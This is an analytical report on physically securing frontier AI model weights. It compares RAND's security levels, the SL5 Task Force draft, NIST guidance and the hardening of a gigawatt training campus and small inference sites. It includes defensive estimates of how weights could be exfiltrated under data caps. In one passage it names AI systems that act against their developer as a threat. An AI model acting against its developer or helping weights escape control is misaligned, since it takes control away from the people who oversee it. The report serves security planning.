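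A vault that released only decryption keys would stay under the cap. But SL4 also prohibits any device that stores or accesses weights from sharing a room with untrusted devices, or from being visible through a window or near a thin wall next to an untrusted space. That rule would cover an accelerator that had just decrypted its part of a checkpoint.

### Weights in use

RAND relies on confidential computing to protect weights in use at SL4, and the experts it interviewed agreed overwhelmingly on its importance. RAND requires the trusted execution environment (TEE) to resist physical attacks, and the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

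Accelerators on sale still don't meet the first condition. The third condition describes a finished model answering questions. Training doesn't fit it because training code has to change the weights and exchange gradients or weights with other accelerators. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", so guards, locks and inspections still have to provide most of the physical protection in a training hall.

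At SL5 a company has two options. The first is a completely isolated network, with no outside connection except for uses critical to production. RAND expects training to happen there, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must review anything that leaves, and each disc or drive used to carry data out may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 20 GB for a 2 TB model.

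The monthly limit of 50 GB is surprisingly loose, because someone could carry out a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in ten months. The reviewers would have to catch it, since SL4's tighter cap covers network connections and not discs.

The second option is a device like a hardware security module but built for machine learning, which did not exist when RAND proposed it. The weights would stay inside a sealed enclosure, where the device could run or fine-tune the model, and its hardware would provide no way to output them. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals, because even authorised staff could reach the weights only through a few fixed operations. It expects every model in everyday use to run on such devices, on either the developer's premises or a customer's.

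RAND left many design questions open, including how the devices would synchronise weights across accelerators during training, how a company would copy a model onto more devices as demand grew, and how to stop someone from working out the weights from gradients and the model's answers. If training inside the devices proves impractical, RAND would have the company train in the isolated network and load the finished model into a device there. No other kind of storage device could leave that network.

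### Is this a vault design?

RAND's SL5 resembles a hardened campus during training and a collection of very small vaults afterwards, though these sealed devices must still sit inside a setup protected to SL4. RAND also wants any system that contains or can access the weights to be protected to a standard equivalent to the one the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, its category for closely held intelligence. Governments keep such material in specially built rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). An accelerator in a training run has access to weights, so its hall would need that kind of protection.

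*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND study, proposes a building program that fits this reading. It argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The program would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The second stage would be hard to justify if a small secure site were enough for training.

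RAND's experts agreed less firmly than the lists suggest. They largely converged on SL1 and SL2 but differed more at the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the SL3 measures did stop every attacker, a well-guarded commercial campus would be enough, with no need for a vault or a hardened campus. The measures that would reduce productivity most were the most controversial.

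They also disagreed about limiting output rates. Some called such limits incredibly useful and easy to tolerate, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The dispute matters for both designs because these limits are the last defence if an attacker takes over the machines inside.

### The SL5 Task Force's zones

Thiergart and colleagues say more directly which rooms need protection. Their version 0.1 draft describes two nested areas and everything outside them.

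| Area | What belongs there | Physical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Enclave | Training, fine-tuning, running protected models, and research that looks inside them | In a Red Zone, within one facility |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Other model development, experiments that AI models design and run, lower-risk models, staff access points | In Red Zones, which may be at several sites |
| Black Zone | Systems with no network path to protected information | No Red Zone construction; may be in the same facility |

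The SL5 Network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. A company would use it to develop, train and internally deploy its models. It can include distant offices (the draft's example is San Francisco), but every machine on it and every place where staff log in must be in a Red Zone, built to the US government's rules for SCIFs.

The Weight Enclave, which includes the training cluster, is an inner part of this network with stricter rules. Staff cannot write and run code interactively there. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters, and only code on the approved list can run. The draft also sets chip requirements that current products only partly meet.

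If a run fills two of a campus's six halls, the Weight Enclave would be those two halls. The hardened area would also include any building with machines or desks connected to the SL5 Network.

Thiergart and colleagues extend the boundary beyond the weights because their list of critical assets also includes research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. The list includes model inputs, which an attacker could poison, and outputs, which an attacker could use to train a copy. Many of these assets can't be confined to a vault because researchers have to work with them every day.

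A company worried only about stolen weights and keys may need to follow fewer of the government's construction rules. According to the draft, which rules apply depends on whether the company prioritizes that kind of theft or also wants to stop sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and AI systems that act against their developer. But Thiergart and colleagues don't list which rules would no longer apply, and the requirement for Red Zones still covers the whole SL5 Network.

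### Which halls can stay outside

The draft would let a company harden only part of a campus. It applies to "covered models", meaning those that pass capability thresholds the company sets itself. A hall that works only on other models and has no network path to protected information could be a Black Zone, even if it is next to a Weight Enclave. This fits the arrangement in which a training run stays in two of six halls, if the company also separates the networks.

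A company may not know how capable a model is until training is well advanced. If it waits for test results before declaring the model covered, readable weights may already have spent weeks in ordinary halls. Nevo suggests using the pilot sites as emergency homes for models that turn out to need protection after training. Such a site could protect a model from then on, but it could not undo a theft that happened during training. A cautious company would therefore have to treat any run that might cross the threshold as covered from its first day.

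The cap on outbound data also tends to enlarge the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues require a cap low enough that stealing the weights would take impractically long, but they give no figure. RAND's cap of 100 GB a year would allow the whole enclave to send out about 800 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token. That is very little for a company whose models do much of its research.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to manage with less bandwidth. The company could strip out a model's reasoning before releasing its answer, send only combined results, or have the protected model write a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out. It could also move data-heavy systems into the enclave so that their traffic never crosses the boundary, but this would enlarge the area under the strictest rules.

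### One facility, and couriers between sites

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, so a company that trains at several sites needs several enclaves. It cannot connect them directly by network. To move more data than the outbound cap allows, it has to send encrypted drives or other physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across distant sites infeasible. They speculatively suggest reinforcement learning in which couriers bring the sites' gradients together once a day. In the low-communication pre-training that Douillard and colleagues tested, each group of machines exchanged a complete set of weights every 24 steps. At the idealised Kimi K2 run's 16 seconds per step, a daily exchange would come only every 5,400 steps. Reinforcement learning steps are slower. At the GLM-5.2 run's 263 seconds per step, a daily exchange would come about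 every 330 steps, which is much closer to 24 but still well above it.

The rule could also matter within a campus, because the draft does not define a facility. If a campus of six halls counts as one facility, a Weight Enclave could span several buildings. Thiergart and colleagues seem to expect this, since they require hardened, alarmed conduits for the enclave's traffic between buildings, even when it is encrypted. If each building counts separately, no training run could use more than one building. A company planning a gigawatt campus would need to know which definition applies before it laid out the halls.

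### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Weight Enclaves should be physically separated by rack, by room or by building. The question concerns how to separate the enclave from the rest of the SL5 Network. It doesn't reopen the choice between a vault and a campus, because the enclave and the rest of the network both have to be in Red Zones.

| Separation by | What it would mean on a campus |
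|---|---|
| Rack | Training racks could share a hall with other SL5 machines |
| Room | Training would need its own halls, but other SL5 systems could use the same building |
| Building | Training would need buildings to itself |

The answer would greatly affect cost and flexibility. Separation by rack would let a company reassign part of a hall from training to other research by changing the racks and their connections, while separation by building would force it to decide years ahead how much floor space each activity needed. In all three cases, the hall has to withstand an attack by a state.

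Several other open questions affect the boundary, including how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether two encryption devices in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state. The rule about couriers might be relaxed if they can, but otherwise connecting a distant office to the SL5 Network becomes doubtful.

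A government agency accredits a real SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Until the method of separation and the size of the outbound cap are agreed, two companies could build quite different sites and both describe them as SL5.

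These questions need answers before construction because the Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 quickly. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives a target of three to six months from the decision. No company could rebuild a campus in that time, so the halls would need suitable walls, conduits and rack space from the start, even if the company ran them under ordinary rules until the switch. The institute thinks that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research, which is the situation the draft is mainly designed for.

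### Standards that stop at the network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on guidance for AI data centers. Its July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides a data center into four zones: computing, data storage, access (where outside requests arrive) and management.

The zones in this division are network functions, not rooms, so giving storage its own zone does not mean putting it in a vault. Guo and Tomlinson note that accelerators keep the weights and gradients in nearby memory during training. In their scheme, the computing zone needs protection as much as the storage zone does. For high-security sites, they mention limits on the rate of incoming and outgoing data, and in some cases air-gapping.

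Guo and Tomlinson's draft sets no physical boundary. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to separate NIST work. It also treats training across several data centers very differently from the SL5 Task Force. It describes the risk that attackers will intercept traffic between sites but does not propose banning the links. The draft is written for the whole industry, including data centers that many customers share, and not only for facilities meant to stop the most capable states.

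NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines and write that AI data centers still lack their own established security standards.

The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in February by examining standards that companies already use, including NIST's general security controls, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audits common among cloud providers. It considered a data center with a single owner and a single user that trains frontier models, the case closest to the one here. It found that these standards are sound for ordinary data centers but were not designed with AI training in mind.

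It finds that conventional standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, which the operator can inspect at the edge. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between accelerators, over links that have no inspection points and carry too much data for the usual monitoring tools. Someone who gets onto those links is already past the defences the standards describe, which is one reason a boundary around storage is not enough.

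The Foundation for American Innovation also found that data center standards rarely call for adequate protection against leaking electronic signals, except at classified sites. It recommends adapting NIST's strictest general controls until an AI-specific standard exists. It also calls for strong controls on checkpoint storage, which is its closest advice to guarding a vault, but it does not present them as a substitute for protecting the cluster. A month later, Thiergart and colleagues published their draft as a set of additions to NIST's controls, which is the form the foundation recommends.

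### What companies have promised

AI companies' own policies have been much less specific about buildings. RAND noted in 2024 that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's tied security to a model's risks but did not yet define concrete security plans.

Nevo later criticised the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Physically, SL2 means a guarded data center that admits only authorised people, and RAND counts any standard cloud provider's site as meeting it. Nevo found that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies, so these commitments may be different at the end of 2026.

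Security staff at some of these companies have helped with the SL5 draft, whose acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed does not mean that a person endorses everything in the draft, and it does not commit their employer to anything.

### The documents compared

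| Document | Area that must withstand a state | Treatment of training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL4 | Every protected setup, from one device to a whole data center | Inside a protected setup, because of the outbound cap | Benchmark, 2024 |
| RAND, SL5 | Every system that holds or can access weights | In a completely isolated network | Benchmark, 2024; RAND then judged it out of reach |
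| Thiergart and colleagues | The whole SL5 Network, including connected offices | In a Weight Enclave within one facility | Preliminary draft 0.1, March 2026 |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Not set; NIST is covering buildings separately | In the computing zone, with weights in accelerator memory | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Not set; finds existing physical standards too weak against states | The main subject, for sites with one owner and one user | Gap analysis, February 2026 |

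## How much of a gigawatt campus would have to be hardened?

The SL5 draft would put every hall that trains a protected model inside a Red Zone. On a gigawatt campus, that could be anywhere from two halls to nearly all of them. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would need about 5 percent of the accelerators on a campus like the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Reinforcement learning, experiments and the company's own use of the model could raise the share to about 40 percent. A training run ten times larger would alone take up half the campus.

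### The campus at Abilene

*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Epoch AI database entry updated in November 2026, lists eight buildings on the campus, each with 103 MW of power for computing equipment, for a total of 824 MW. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that the site cost $31.2 billion and ranks it third among known AI data centers by the electrical power of its computing equipment. Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them. Cooling and other equipment also need electricity, and Crusoe (2025), which built the campus, puts the total capacity at 1.2 gigawatts.

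Crusoe designed each building to run up to 50,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators on a single network. At 72 accelerators per rack, that is about 700 racks per building. The whole campus would have 400,000 accelerators in about 5,600 racks.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's construction filing for Building 3, *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), lists a single-storey structure of 484,960 square feet with a $292 million shell. The department's 2024 page for Building 2 lists four data halls and an office, with another $384 million to fit them out. If all eight buildings follow that plan, the campus has 32 halls. Each would hold about 12,500 accelerators in 174 racks and draw 26 MW.

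These buildings cover only about a tenth of the site, by Epoch AI's measurements. The rest includes two electrical substations, gas turbines and rows of chillers. Lockwood describes plans for a 360.5 MW gas plant to supply backup power. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's page for Building 5 also lists a small guard house and a building for fire pumps. Weights never pass through any of these facilities. A company worried only about theft could therefore leave most of the land under ordinary protection, though sabotage is a separate problem.

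Oracle expects the finished campus to provide 1,000 long-term jobs, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026). An earlier Oracle fact sheet (2025) gives nearly 1,700, including a nearby expansion. Both figures are far above the low tens of people that some of RAND's experts would allow near the weights.

### What it takes to harden a hall

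Thiergart and colleagues take most of their construction rules from ICD 705, the US government's directive for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to stop eavesdropping. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must stay shut and be shielded. Builders must also seal every opening for power, cooling, air and fire suppression.

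Computers give off faint radio signals, so the hall needs shielding to contain those signals. It also needs its own power conditioning, because changes in a power line's current can reveal something about the work inside. Racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding around each enclosure. All equipment must use wired connections, which rules out Wi-Fi, wireless sensors and technicians' tablets.

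Every entrance and exit must have a vestibule, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. Sensors check that nobody has followed an authorised person inside. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and they must work in pairs. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one level below, needs an escort at all times.

Sensors must cover every entrance, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is in approved locked containers, and within 5 minutes if it is out in the open. The readable weights in a running accelerator seem closer to material in the open. If the Abilene site were square, it would measure about 1.9 kilometers on a side, and guards could drive across it in about three minutes. But the TEE.fail attack also reportedly takes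 three minutes at the machine, so the fences, walls and doors would have to delay an intruder until the guards arrived.

The existing buildings fall well short of these rules. According to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, Building 3 has a steel frame, insulated metal panels and a glazed curtain wall. The builder would have to remove the glass and add a continuous shield behind the panels, above the ceiling and under the floor.

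This rough calculation of the total requirements assumes that each building is 30 feet high with a square footprint, and that each hall has one door for people and one for equipment, not counting emergency exits.

| Requirement | Grows with | One building | Eight buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded shell | Area | 1.05 million sq ft | 8.4 million sq ft |
| Motion detection | Area | 485,000 sq ft | 3.9 million sq ft |
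| Shielded rack enclosures | Racks | 700 | 5,600 |
| Power conditioning | Power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Large coolant pipes to seal | Power | 6 | 48 |
| Entry vestibules | Doors | 8 | 64 |
| Protected cable routes | Links between buildings | None | 7 to 28 |
| A pair of staff on duty at all times | People | 10 | 80 |

The floor and roof make up more than 90 percent of the shell, so shielding costs depend mostly on floor area. The floor is the hardest part to shield later, because the racks stand on it.

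The pipe figure comes from the heat the cooling system has to remove. If water warms by 10°C passing through a building, carrying away 103 MW takes about 2.5 cubic meters of water per second. At 3 meters per second, that flow requires three supply pipes and three return pipes, each 60 centimeters across. A person could crawl through an empty pipe that wide, so each one needs a barrier as well as a seal. Narrower pipes would keep people from crawling through but require more openings.

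Of everything that has to be hardened, cable routes can multiply fastest as buildings are added. Eight buildings need at least seven routes to connect them all, and 28 if every pair has a direct link. Each route that carries a Weight Enclave's traffic needs hardened, alarmed conduit. A training run that stays in one building avoids this expense.

The staffing row depends on how a company reads the two-person rule. If the rule applies only when someone is inside, an empty hall needs nobody. If it requires two people at all hours, each position takes about five employees to cover nights, weekends and leave. One pair per building then requires 80 people across the campus, and one pair per hall requires 320.

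Routine repairs would require a fairly small cleared staff. Meta reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and at that rate the campus would have about 115 a day. If half of them needed a two-hour visit by a pair of technicians, about 47 cleared employees could handle those repairs. Larger jobs would be more disruptive. To replace a whole hall's hardware, the company would have to either escort large crews for weeks or remove the weights, let the crews work freely and inspect everything afterwards.

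There is no public estimate of the cost of building an Abilene-sized hall to these rules. But the shell and fit-out of one building cost about $676 million, or 17 percent of the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the building with its computers. Even if hardening doubled both costs, it would add about $5.4 billion to a $31.2 billion campus. Delays, restrictions on staff and lost flexibility could easily matter more than the added construction cost.

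### An existing machine under guard

The US government already protects a whole supercomputer, El Capitan, which does classified work on the country's nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (Axios, *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*, 2025). A vault for the stored files would not be enough, because El Capitan's processors need readable data to run a simulation, just as accelerators need readable weights.

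The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory occupies about 6,000 square feet of windowless floor and draws 30 MW at its peak, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. The door has a secret code, and the laboratory around the building has its own strict security. Staff in the laboratory's Limited Areas may not carry phones, tablets, fitness trackers or wireless headphones, according to one of its job notices. To enter the site's vault-type rooms or SCIFs, the Department of Energy requires visitors to have both a pass and authorisation based on their need to know what is inside.

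| | El Capitan | One Abilene hall | One Abilene building | Abilene campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 30 MW | 26 MW | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Compared with El Capitan | 1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 27 |

El Capitan therefore draws slightly more power than a single hall at Abilene, and a full gigawatt is 33 times El Capitan's draw. Measured by power, the entire Livermore Computing Center is smaller than one Abilene building. To prepare for El Capitan, the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, raised the center's electrical capacity from 45 to 85 MW. The project also more than doubled the cooling capacity and came in under its $100 million budget, according to *The Road to El Capitan* (Auten and Epperly). Large power and cooling projects are evidently possible at a secure site, though that budget did not include building a new secure campus.

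El Capitan is much more compact than the halls at Abilene. At El Capitan's power density, the equipment in one Abilene building would fit in about 21,000 square feet, less than 5 percent of the building's floor. The comparison is rough because the Abilene figure includes offices, corridors and electrical rooms, but it suggests that a company could shrink the hardened area by packing the racks together and keeping other equipment outside the shield. A shell around 21,000 square feet, again 30 feet high, would have a surface of about 60,000 square feet instead of more than a million.

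A company could let ordinary crews build and test a hall before any protected weights arrive, but it would then have to search the hall for anything an intruder had left behind. Livermore brought El Capitan into service in a similar way. Contract workers from the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, installed the machine, and journalists toured the site in December 2024. Officials told them that it would join the classified network in mid-March 2025 (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*). *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, 2025) describes a formal milestone to certify that the machine was ready for its classified environment.

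Steel industrial buildings can also meet government rules for secure rooms. The Department of Energy describes a workshop at Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, with a high steel bay designed as a secure vault. The whole workshop building is 16,600 square feet, about 3% of the area of one Abilene building. The published precedents therefore support hardening a hall or a compact block much better than hardening 32 halls at once.

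### How many halls does training need?

Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The number of accelerators such a run needs depends on their speed and how long the company is willing to wait.

Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Divided among 400,000 accelerators, this is 5 × 10¹⁵ each. Training with 16-bit numbers runs at about half that speed, and large runs typically achieve around 40 percent of the maximum. Each accelerator therefore does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A 60-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs

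10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400) ≈ 19,300 accelerators

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. They would fill about 270 racks and draw 40 MW, or a little more than El Capitan. Two of Abilene's 32 halls would be enough. They would still be enough, though only just, if confidential computing slowed training by 21 percent, as it did in one of Verma and Drean's tests.

| Size of the run | Accelerators for 60 days | Racks | Power | Share of Abilene |
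|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 19,300 | 270 | 40 MW | 5 percent |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 57,900 | 800 | 119 MW | 14 percent |
| 10²⁷ | 193,000 | 2,700 | 397 MW | 48 percent |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 386,000 | 5,400 | 795 MW | 96 percent |

The last row is close to the most the campus could do in 60 days. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models, and it doesn't cover the size of other companies' runs. A company planning a campus also has to consider the models it will train several years from now. But it can use less space by training for longer, since the same run needs half as many accelerators if it is given twice as long.

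Pre-training is only part of the work that needs readable weights. If one model goes through reinforcement learning while the company pre-trains the next, both need hardened space at the same time. Researchers also fine-tune protected models and study their internals, and employees and AI agents use the models for everyday work, including writing code.

The SL5 draft requires Red Zones for experiments that AI models design and run, so these experiments need hardened space even if they never access the weights. A company that relies on AI models for much of its research could therefore need far more hardened space for experiments than for training.

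AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so the next table is illustrative. It gives reinforcement learning and experiments as many accelerators as a 10²⁶ run, and the company's internal use a quarter of the campus.

| Work inside the hardened area | Total accelerators | Share of Abilene | Halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training one model | 19,300 | 5 percent | 2 |
| Also reinforcement learning on another | 38,600 | 10 percent | 4 |
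| Also experiments | 57,900 | 14 percent | 5 |
| Also internal use | 158,000 | 39 percent | 13 |

Internal use makes up most of the total because it continues after training ends and grows with the number of people and agents using the model. A company that devoted half the campus to internal use would have to harden about 64 percent of it. The company could reduce this share by using weaker, unprotected models for routine work and the protected model only for tasks that need it.

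### A hardened block inside an ordinary campus

These figures suggest a third design, a hardened block for training inside an otherwise ordinary campus. At Abilene, the block would naturally be one building, because Crusoe put each building's accelerators on a single network. A training run there would need no protected cables to other buildings, and the building's 50,000 accelerators could complete 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, or 2.6 × 10²⁶ in 60 days.

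Livermore already keeps a protected machine, El Capitan, in the same data center as Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design for unclassified work, according to Axios. Both are inside a guarded laboratory, but a hardened block on a commercial campus would have customers' equipment and hundreds of less thoroughly vetted workers nearby. The block would need its own fence and guards, because many of those workers would be allowed inside the campus perimeter.

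If hardening doubled the cost of the shell and fit-out, hardening one building would add about 2 percent to the cost of the campus, and hardening all eight would add 17 percent. If staff were spread evenly, about 125 of the 1,000 would work in the hardened building. That is still more than the low tens, but vetting 125 people thoroughly is much easier than vetting 1,000.

The main drawback is that the hardened area is fixed while training runs keep changing. A later run of 10²⁷ operations would take 231 days in one building. The company would have to accept the delay, harden more buildings or move part of the run into ordinary halls, which would expose the weights there.

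A block can also be too large. When it has no protected work to do, the company cannot easily use the block's accelerators to serve customers, because the outbound cap allows so little data to leave. A one-building block costs $3.9 billion, or about $2.1 million a day over an assumed five years. If it stood idle a fifth of the time, the company would waste more than $150 million a year, though it could use some of that idle time for experiments and internal work.

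Moving hardware across the boundary is also slow. Staff have to inspect each accelerator for tampering before it enters the block, and they have to erase or destroy any drive that might hold part of a checkpoint before its server leaves. On an ordinary campus, an operator can reassign accelerators from one job to another with a software command.

Converting an existing building would be harder than building a secure one from the start. Fitting out Building 2 was scheduled to take nine months, from March to December 2025, and Building 1 took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Both are longer than the six months in which the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5. A conversion would also require removing about 700 racks to shield the floor. At the rate above, losing the building for nine months would cost nearly $600 million, not counting construction.

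Harris and Harris, who want security designed in from the start, suggest first testing designs on a very small system, such as a single accelerator or a group of eight with a simulated network. Specialists could try to break into it, and the builders could fix any weaknesses found before scaling up. A company could do this while still designing the block, when changing a wall or a pipe opening costs little.

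On a new campus, the company could also build a second building with the shielded floor, sealed openings and space for vestibules, but run it under ordinary rules until the company needed the room for a larger model. If these features doubled the cost of the shell, they would add $292 million, or less than 1 percent of the cost of the campus. The company would not have to tear up the floor later, but it would still have to install the remaining equipment, get enough staff cleared and inspect 700 racks before using the building for protected weights.

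## Is a small secure site enough once training is finished?

A small secure site can be enough for a finished model with a limited number of users, but a popular public product needs thousands of copies of the model, often in buildings the company doesn't own. A company's own AI agents may need only part of one hall, but they constantly write and run new code, which a site with fixed software can't easily allow.

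### What changes when training ends

The weights don't change during inference, so the site needs no gradients, optimizer values or frequent checkpoints. Staff can load the weights once from a drive, and a failed machine can reload the same copy.

Inference also produces little traffic. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer is 4 KB, while restarting the training of a trillion-parameter model requires 14 TB of data.

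Suppose 1,000 intelligence analysts each send 50 requests a day. For each request, the model generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which stay inside the site, and an answer of 1,000 tokens. That is 250 million tokens a day, or about 2,900 a second. If the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2 does, a rack of 72 accelerators like those at Abilene could in theory generate

72 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 million tokens per second

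Here 10¹⁵ is the number of useful operations one accelerator performs per second, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. Real systems are much slower because the accelerators spend much of their time reading weights from memory. But even at 100,000 tokens a second, one rack would have more than 30 times the capacity the analysts need on average.

Their answers would total 200 MB a day. Even if an attacker could replace every answer with a piece of the model, getting a 4-bit copy out would take almost seven years.

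*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to use few sites. Countries that agreed to limit AI would have to monitor every place where a model runs, so the paper proposes keeping the weights in a small number of data centers during both training and use.

### RAND's secure inference data center

The most developed proposal for such a site is the secure inference data center in RAND's August 2026 report. RAND divides the site into partitions so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the others. The partitions are connected by data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical cable with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Formally verified protocols govern what passes between partitions. RAND designs the site from the overall concept down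 to the circuits and includes only the features the site needs.

Here is how one analyst's request could pass through a site with these parts. The details are illustrative.

1. The request reaches an intake computer that has no access to the weights. It accepts only plain text up to a set length.
2. A diode carries the text to the partition that holds the model. Nothing can travel back, so an attacker who controls the intake computer can't use this link to read the weights.
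3. The accelerators run the model with software that the builders fixed in advance. The model can't browse the web or run programs.
4. A release computer checks that the answer is text of an allowed length and belongs to a request that came in.
5. A second diode carries the answer to a delivery computer outside, where the analyst collects it. An attacker can't send commands in along this link.

Diodes make the system less convenient, because the receiving computer can't confirm that a message arrived. The sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

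The second diode carries data outward, so the site depends on the release computer to stop weights from leaving through it. Formal verification would help most on that computer. With this method, engineers write a rule as a mathematical statement and prove that the design obeys it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A useful rule would allow only one answer of limited length to leave for each request. The proof would not rule out hidden information in that answer, so the site would also need a cap on its total output.

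Developers already use formal verification in equipment that passes data between networks with different security levels. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application, describes such equipment running a formally verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system, inside a TEE. But in a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, a conference about one such microkernel, Anjana Rajan warns that the complete system may remain unpredictable even if every component behaves exactly as proved.

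### Five decisions that make the site smaller and simpler

Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) described their approach to a similar problem in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk at MIT in March. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, instead of a list of threats, and listed the steps a data center has to perform. They then removed as many steps and features as they could and worked out what rules the remaining parts had to follow. This led to five decisions, shown here with their likely effects.

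| Decision | Security benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delays | Staff can shut the site down for inspection | Users sometimes wait |
| Fixed software and no networking | No remote logins or online updates | New features need a slow, controlled update |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Fewer unused features to attack | More engineering before opening |
| Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in a doctored part | Spare parts must be on site or go without |
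| Minimal staff on site | Fewer people to bribe or impersonate | Repairs wait for a visit |

The last two decisions are much easier at a small site. At the failure rate Meta reported for training, a rack of servers would be interrupted about once every seven weeks. The rate may be different for inference, but a site this small could plausibly manage with occasional visits and a spare rack.

Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". This challenges whole-campus hardening, which does much the same with ordinary halls. But they presented it as a lesson from their design work, without measurements. A training campus also can't remove as many features as an inference site can.

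### What can be built now

RAND thinks organisations could build such a site today because the parts are proven, but a prototype still has to show that they work together. RAND recommends starting detailed design, prototyping and pilot deployments. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies and expects the technology to be needed within one or two years.

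Some technology that would help secure a small site is not yet available. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts which areas of AI security work were most important. A tamper-proof module for holding weights ranked eighth, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. Without the module, a site built now would have to rely more on its walls, guards and partitions.

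National security is the easiest fit among the uses RAND recommends, because governments already use isolated computers for secret work. Kobuke, of Google Public Sector, describes a transportable, air-gapped Google system that the US Air Force can use for work classified up to Secret. That is below the Top Secret standard RAND wants for weights, but it shows that some users will accept a small system with no outside connection.

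The intermittent service that Comer and Young chose is less suitable for emergency response. An emergency agency might accept waiting ten minutes for an answer, but not a site that is closed for inspection during a flood. The agency would probably need two sites that never close at the same time.

### Three uses of very different sizes

The case for a small site weakens as the number of users grows. The next table compares the 1,000 analysts with two other hypothetical uses, again assuming 100,000 tokens a second per rack. In the first, the company runs 100,000 internal agents, each generating 50 tokens a second. In the second, a public product has 500 million daily users, who each make ten requests a day, and each request takes 2,000 tokens to answer. The company builds twice the capacity that average demand requires so that it can handle busy hours.

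| Use | Tokens per second, on average | Racks | Hardware interruptions at Meta's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 analysts | 2,900 | 1 | One every seven weeks |
| 100,000 internal agents | 5 million | 50 | One a day |
| 500 million public users | 116 million | 2,300 | 48 a day |

If each copy of the model runs on eight accelerators, the public product would need about 21,000 copies. The racks for those copies would fill about 40 percent of the Abilene campus, so a company could in principle put them all in one hardened site.

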